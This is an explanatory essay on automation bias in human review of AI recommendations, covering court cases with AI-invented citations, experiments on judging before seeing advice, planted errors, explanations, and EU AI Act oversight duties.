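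The judge may have been right not to defer. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed the trial further in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024). They found that the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of bail decisions, and that following it alone would generally have produced worse decisions. The trial took place in one county, so other judges might respond differently. It also did not record how closely the judge read the assessment, so the small effect could mean either that the judge considered it and found nothing new or that the judge hardly looked at it.

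### When judges sign what others have drafted

Judges have been less resistant to text from language models. Demir notes that the recorded cases of AI-invented material now include judges' own orders. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. They later told Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review.

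In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case the same year, the trial judge signed an order prepared by one side's lawyer rather than by court staff, as judges often do. The appeals court found that the order relied on cases that did not exist, and suspected that AI had generated them.

These episodes resemble the Alabama law firm more than the Kentucky courts. In Kentucky, judges were used to making bail decisions themselves, so accepting a score changed what they did. But judges were also used to receiving drafts from clerks and lawyers, and signing an AI-written draft can feel no different from signing any other. A judge who routinely trusts the drafter would miss an error that routinely opening every cited case would catch. Three cases are too few to show how common either routine is.

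### Habits from an older system

In *Shackled to the Status Quo*, Polites and Karahanna (2012) proposed that habitual use of an existing system leads to inertia, a tendency to keep using it even when better alternatives exist. In their model, inertia makes a new system seem harder to use and less advantageous, and also directly reduces people's intention to use it. Their survey data largely supported the model.

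The model explains the Kentucky pattern better than UTAUT2 does, because the UTAUT2 habit scale measures only habitual use of the technology under study. A judge who has set bail for 20 years and a newly appointed judge could both report no habit of using the risk score and get the same result on the scale, although the first has a strong competing habit and the second has none. However, Polites and Karahanna studied intentions to use a system, so their results do not show whether people with old habits check a new system's output more carefully.

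An older habit of opening each cited case in a database can protect a lawyer from invented citations, but it protects less if the database changes. One Louisiana lawyer told the court that she had verified her citations with Westlaw, a research service that lawyers have relied on for decades. According to 404 Media, she had mistakenly used a version with AI-assisted research and said she now understood that it could produce fictitious cases.

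A lawyer in Washington, DC, had used Westlaw for 20 years before he started using an AI research tool from its competitor Lexis. He said he had "never had a problem" with the tool, and he filed its citations without double-checking them despite a warning from the company. Yet in an evaluation that Demir cites, commercial AI legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. The lawyer may have carried over his trust in a traditional database to a tool that needed much more checking.

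## What restores checking

A lawyer who trusts an AI research tool as much as the database it replaced may only need to learn how often the tool is wrong. A loan officer who clicks "approve" before thinking may already know that, so another warning would probably change little. Under Venkatesh and colleagues' account of habit, the lawyer needs new beliefs, while the loan officer needs a new cue. Distracted reviewers need fewer competing tasks, and those who skip checks on purpose need easier checks or a stronger reason to do them.

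Because most experiments on these remedies last one session, they tell us more about preventing unchecked acceptance than about breaking an established habit.

### Changing the cue or the response

If a green box prompts an officer to click "approve", the bank could redesign the box, ask for a written reason instead of a click, or hide the score until the officer records a decision. Researchers call measures like the last one "cognitive forcing functions". *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis slow people down.

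*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested the effect of judging first on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read descriptions of classroom situations and, for each one, chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group chose before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. Six of the 12 recommendations were right and six were misleading, and the trainees did not learn which were which. One misleading recommendation treated a student as disengaged for rarely volunteering answers, even though the student took notes and finished the work.

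| | Judged first | Saw advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading advice: right answer | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading advice: copied in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Misleading advice: another mistake | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Right advice: right answer | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Making a judgment before seeing the advice cut the copying of misleading advice by nearly half. It made no clear difference when the advice was right, though the study was too small to rule out a loss.

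Half of the advice was misleading, which makes judging first look more useful than it would be with an accurate tool. If a tool were right in 950 of 1,000 cases and Yan's percentages held, judging first would add about eight right decisions in the 50 cases with wrong advice (50 × 0.162) and lose nine or ten in the other 950 (950 × 0.010). The true loss could be zero or much larger, so a hospital with a very accurate tool can't assume judging first would help overall.

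The trainees who judged first spent somewhat less time than those who saw the advice first, but the advice-first group also had an extra prompt to reread each scenario. A reviewer who now accepts recommendations in two seconds would certainly need more time to judge first.

Judging first did not help physicians in an experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. Its actual accuracy was 90% for the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

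In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, physicians who had judged first were right 52.1% of the time, and those who had seen the advice first were right 64.6% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so every error meant agreeing with the AI. The two groups therefore accepted about 48% and 35% of the wrong recommendations, respectively. The sound and picture in this block also came from different recordings, which may have added to the confusion.

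The physicians' first judgments did not become less accurate as the AI got worse, but the physicians became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's reported 96% accuracy led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable. The trainee teachers could reread a scenario and find the detail that contradicted the advice, which may be easier than trusting one's own ear over the AI.

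Other results are also mixed. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Forcing functions reduced their acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, and the two worked about equally well when the advice was right, but people liked the forcing functions less. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of AI advice on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

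In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) point out that people who judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation must still make sense of that recommendation afterwards, and may be anchored to their own answer. They suggest automating less. For example, an AI could list the evidence for and against each diagnosis without choosing one. A reviewer can't accept a recommendation out of habit if the AI doesn't give one, though they might start skimming the evidence instead.

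### Changing what reviewers believe about the AI

General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

Telling people where an AI tends to fail seems more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment, covering three kinds of task, in which this helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. A bank could tell officers that its model misreads the payslips of people with two jobs, so they know what to look for. The case-by-case accuracy ratings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* also directed physicians' attention to particular recommendations.

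Reviewers may also learn from seeing the system fail, as the students in the spacecraft experiment did. An employer could arrange this by planting known errors among real recommendations and telling reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Suppose a loan officer sees 200 recommendations a week and the model is wrong in one. If the bank plants four more errors, the officer has five times as many chances to catch one, and learns immediately whether they caught the planted ones.

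Planted errors also let the bank estimate *w*, the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer accepts. If an officer accepts 12 of 40 planted errors over ten weeks, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. The bank must keep planted errors from affecting real applicants, and it should also check whether officers start rejecting more correct recommendations. Feedback alone may not be enough. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 160 students in which feedback designed to correct the students' trust in an automated adviser did not help.

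### Why explanations often fail

An explanation should help a reviewer see when the AI is wrong, but Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate.

Explaining an AI's recommendation may not make reviewers check it more carefully. People may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and find longer explanations more plausible. Complicated explanations take effort to follow, while very simple ones can hide the uncertainty. Visual explanations can direct attention to the wrong place. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heatmaps that highlighted parts of a mammogram improved accuracy only when the AI was right. The researchers thought the radiologists had concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

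The form of the explanation also matters. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested AI advice on tutoring and found that written reasoning made people more likely to err when the AI was wrong, while highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect. With no explanation, tutors still erred on 66.0% of the wrong suggestions and other online participants on 75.5%. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a news summary of a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues, reports that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most, and that a list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

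Explanations can help if they make checking easier than doing the task oneself. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong advice only when they did this. For example, following a proposed route through a hard maze to see whether it hits a wall is much quicker than solving the maze. A loan officer can't check a paragraph on why an applicant is risky in the same way unless it points to a particular bank statement.

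Romeo and Conti recommend designs that get people to check for themselves. In an experiment with 93 people who selected job candidates, those who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. However, more capable or conscientious people may both check more and decide better. Romeo and Conti also treat automation bias and complacency as interchangeable, so we can't use their review to match remedies to causes.

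### Cheaper checks and accountability

Source links reduce the work of checking. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people rely less on wrong answers when the AI cites sources, while explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. *Is That Clear?* (2026) adds that both sources and explanations can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

In the earlier loan example, if a link to the right page of the bank statement cuts the cost of a check from $15 to $3, the break-even error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, checking would then be worthwhile even for an officer who bears only a tenth of the loss.

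A link to a source helps only if the reviewer opens it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that people can mistake the presence of citations for a sign of accuracy. A lawyer who sees a working link to a real case may be less likely to discover that the case doesn't support the argument.

Le and Kunz linked weak accountability to complacency. In the experiment on selecting job candidates, however, warning people of possible AI errors significantly increased checking, while stressing their responsibility did not. Telling an officer "you are responsible" may matter less than having a manager ask which documents the officer opened. If the employer asks only for a reason, the officer may just copy the AI's explanation into the box.

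### Protecting attention

Reviewers whose attention is short need time at the right point in the task. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 40 people did two kinds of visual task. Having less time to decide after seeing the AI's suggestion made people follow it more closely, while having more time to look before seeing it made them trust their own judgment more. A hospital could apply this by letting radiologists examine a scan, uninterrupted by phone calls, before the AI's marks appear.

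Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers to protect their attention, but they do not test the policy. Rotation could give a tired reviewer a rest and bring in someone who has not yet seen hundreds of correct recommendations. It would do less to weaken a habit if the reviewer moves to another queue with the same screen and "accept" button.

New reviewers also learn from colleagues, as junior doctors did when they saw others dismiss alerts. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who could solve a task alone, accept an AI answer or check it. When they could see others accept answers unchecked, and this made them more likely to do the same, a measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making other people's checks visible reversed the effect. These results depend on the rules programmed into the simulation, so the effect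 still needs to be tested in a real office, where new reviewers could see how often colleagues open the record.

### When the new screen becomes familiar

A redesigned screen is new for only a few weeks. If the old screen triggered a habit, the redesign gives officers a chance to respond differently, but whatever they do next will become linked to the new screen. Officers who find the new "approve" button and keep clicking it could soon have the same habit again.

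Judging before seeing the score could also become automatic. An officer with a long queue might enter "approve" for every applicant just to reveal the score. The bank could detect this from first judgments that take two seconds or never vary. It could also compare them with the decisions of an officer who reviews the same files but never sees the score.

Yan's experiment is unusual in having a follow-up, in which participants judged six new classroom scenarios without AI about two weeks later. Those who had judged first scored 47.2%, those who had seen the advice first scored 40.8%, and those who had never had AI scored 45.2%. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 14.4 percentage points). The follow-up tested only unaided judgment, so it can't show whether those who had judged first were still better at resisting misleading advice.

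### Making checking the habit

An employer could help reviewers form a habit of checking instead of trying to keep them permanently alert. One method is an if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention: "If a score appears, I open the latest bank statement before I click." The officer decides once, and the score then acts as a reminder. In UTAUT2's terms, the plan deliberately uses the stored-intention route, and with enough repetition the automatic route might take over.

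People may be able to check routinely without distrusting the AI. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) reports a survey of 153 chatbot users, most of them students who used chatbots daily. About 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it, and how strongly respondents agreed was practically unrelated to how much they trusted the chatbot (*r* = .01). Pyae interprets checking as a routine that is compatible with trust. This is weak evidence, since the survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and people may say they check more often than they do.

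A habit of checking will probably form more slowly than a habit of clicking to accept, so the bank could make checking quicker by opening the right document automatically. It could also plant errors so that officers who check sometimes find one. The checking routine should start on the first day with a new tool, before officers have practised any other way of using it.

A check can become mechanical, as it did for the students who opened every reading and still missed the wrong diagnosis. A routine should therefore end with a task that requires reading, such as typing in the applicant's latest balance or writing one sentence on what a cited case decided. Typing a number that always appears in the same corner could also become mechanical, so the task should vary.

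*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests several such routines for doctors. They would assess the patient before consulting the AI, look for contradictions, and pause when its advice conflicts with what they find at the bedside. They would also practise on simulated cases with planted errors. These proposals still need testing, preferably over months.

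### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

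Article 14 requires only that the system enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A provider might try to satisfy this with a training slide or an on-screen notice, much like the general warnings that had little effect in experiments. The article does not set a maximum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers may accept, or require anyone to measure that share with planted errors. Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who think the Act does not deal adequately with automation bias.

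These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and helping judges apply the law. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as many medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Banks and hospitals therefore have time to test whether their reviewers catch errors before they have to rely on those reviewers for compliance.

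### Reviewing fewer cases properly

Reducing the number of cases gives reviewers time to check each one, but the employer has to choose the cases well. Suppose an officer has six hours for 120 recommendations, six of which are wrong. A three-minute look catches 20% of errors, and a full check of nine minutes catches 60%:

| Use of the six hours | Wrong recommendations reviewed | Errors caught on average |
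|---|---|---|
| Quick look at all 120 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Full check of 40 at random | 2 | 1.2 |
| Full check of the 40 the model is least sure about | 4 | 2.4 |

Checking a random third of the cases properly catches no more errors here than glancing at all of them. The officer catches twice as many by checking the cases where the model's uncertainty is highest, if those include most of the errors, as the last row assumes. The bank would also need to check a small random sample of the other cases, because a model can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low.

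The radiology researcher Pranav Rajpurkar has proposed a similar division of work, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. AI would read the scans it is confident about, and doctors would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. In his group's study of 227 radiologists, AI assistance did not improve average accuracy, because the radiologists gave its output too little weight.

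However, withholding AI advice in some cases can also cause errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease with an AI that withheld some of its predictions. This reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall but led clinicians to miss more cases of disease. Perhaps some took the lack of a prediction as reassurance.

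### Removing a nominal review

If reviewers can't check properly, removing the review may be better. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm, creating an illusion of control. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds gives patients false reassurance and takes the blame for the software's mistakes.

Even a real review of an AI's answer can lower accuracy. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, the AI alone scored 90%, while doctors scored 85% and 82% with two ways of using AI and 75% with conventional resources. The AI gave a first opinion in one arrangement and a second opinion in the other (*AI Consilium*, 2026).

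The best argument for keeping a reviewer is that the AI may break down. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians were right 81.5% of the time when the AI was 90% accurate and 58.3% of the time when it was always wrong. Having them make the final decision therefore lowered accuracy by 8.5 percentage points in the first situation and raised it by 58.3 in the second. If these were the only two situations and all errors were equally serious, physicians would improve overall accuracy only if more than about one case in eight fell into the second.

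A hospital should notice such a breakdown much sooner, but probably not through individual physicians, since so few of them realised the AI was failing. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor results across many patients. A sudden fall in the share of abnormal heart sounds, for example, would be much easier to see in 5,000 recordings than in ten. Gaube and colleagues likewise distinguish reviewing single outputs from overseeing the whole system, which can lead to retraining it.

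An organisation that removes the reviewer still has duties to the people affected. A bank that lets a model refuse loans by itself has to meet the conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR openly, including the applicant's right to ask for human intervention. Applicants who use that right need someone with the time and authority to read their bank statements. The officer who used to click through every file could read them for the few who ask.
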